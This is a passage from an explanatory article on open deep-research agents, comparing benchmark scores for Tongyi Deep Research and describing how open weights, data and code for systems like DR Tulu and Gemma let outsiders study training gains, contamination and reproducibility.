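The groups that rebuilt WebGPT in 2023 had to work around missing parts. An open agent lets outsiders take a working system apart. Wang and colleagues could do this with Tongyi Deep Research because they had both the agent and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the general language model that Alibaba had trained further to produce it:

| | MedXpertQA | Humanity's Last Exam, subset |
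|---|---|---|
| Original language model | 21.8% | 12.8% |
| Tongyi Deep Research without web search | 28.5% | 15.4% |
| Tongyi Deep Research with web search | 40.6% | 24.8% |

On MedXpertQA, training the model as an agent added about 7 points even when it couldn't search, and searching added another 12. Outsiders can't measure the gain from training alone for OpenAI's deep research, because they don't have the weights of either the agent or the o3 version it started from.

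The researchers say they aimed to measure contamination, not to compare agents, and the study doesn't rank Tongyi against closed agents. Gemini's 99% on MedQA covers the first 100 questions, while Tongyi's 91.3% covers all 1,273, and Gemini visited many more pages that contained the answers.

Researchers can retrain DR Tulu, an open agent from November 2025, as well as run it, because its developers published the code, training data and models. Most open agents learn from short questions with checkable answers, but DR Tulu's developers wanted to train on long reports. They used reinforcement learning with rubrics that they revised as the model changed. OpenAI has described rubric-based training only in outline, but other researchers can study and modify DR Tulu's version of the method.

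Good examples of long research sessions are scarce, according to *OpenResearcher*, a 2026 project that generates them with a fully open process. It notes that an earlier open system, Search-R1, produced sessions of only two to five turns. Tongyi averaged about 16 turns on MedMCQA.

A test comes closest to being fully repeatable when it runs an open-weight model on a saved corpus, as Huang, Yan and colleagues did with Google's Gemma 4 31B and their copy of Wikipedia. Gemma came last of the 16 agents, with 32.0%, but outsiders can obtain the model, the documents and the research procedure. Only the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is closed. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has public weights, agreed with the human labels almost as well (0.87 against 0.89), so a group repeating the test years later could use it as the judge and lose little accuracy.
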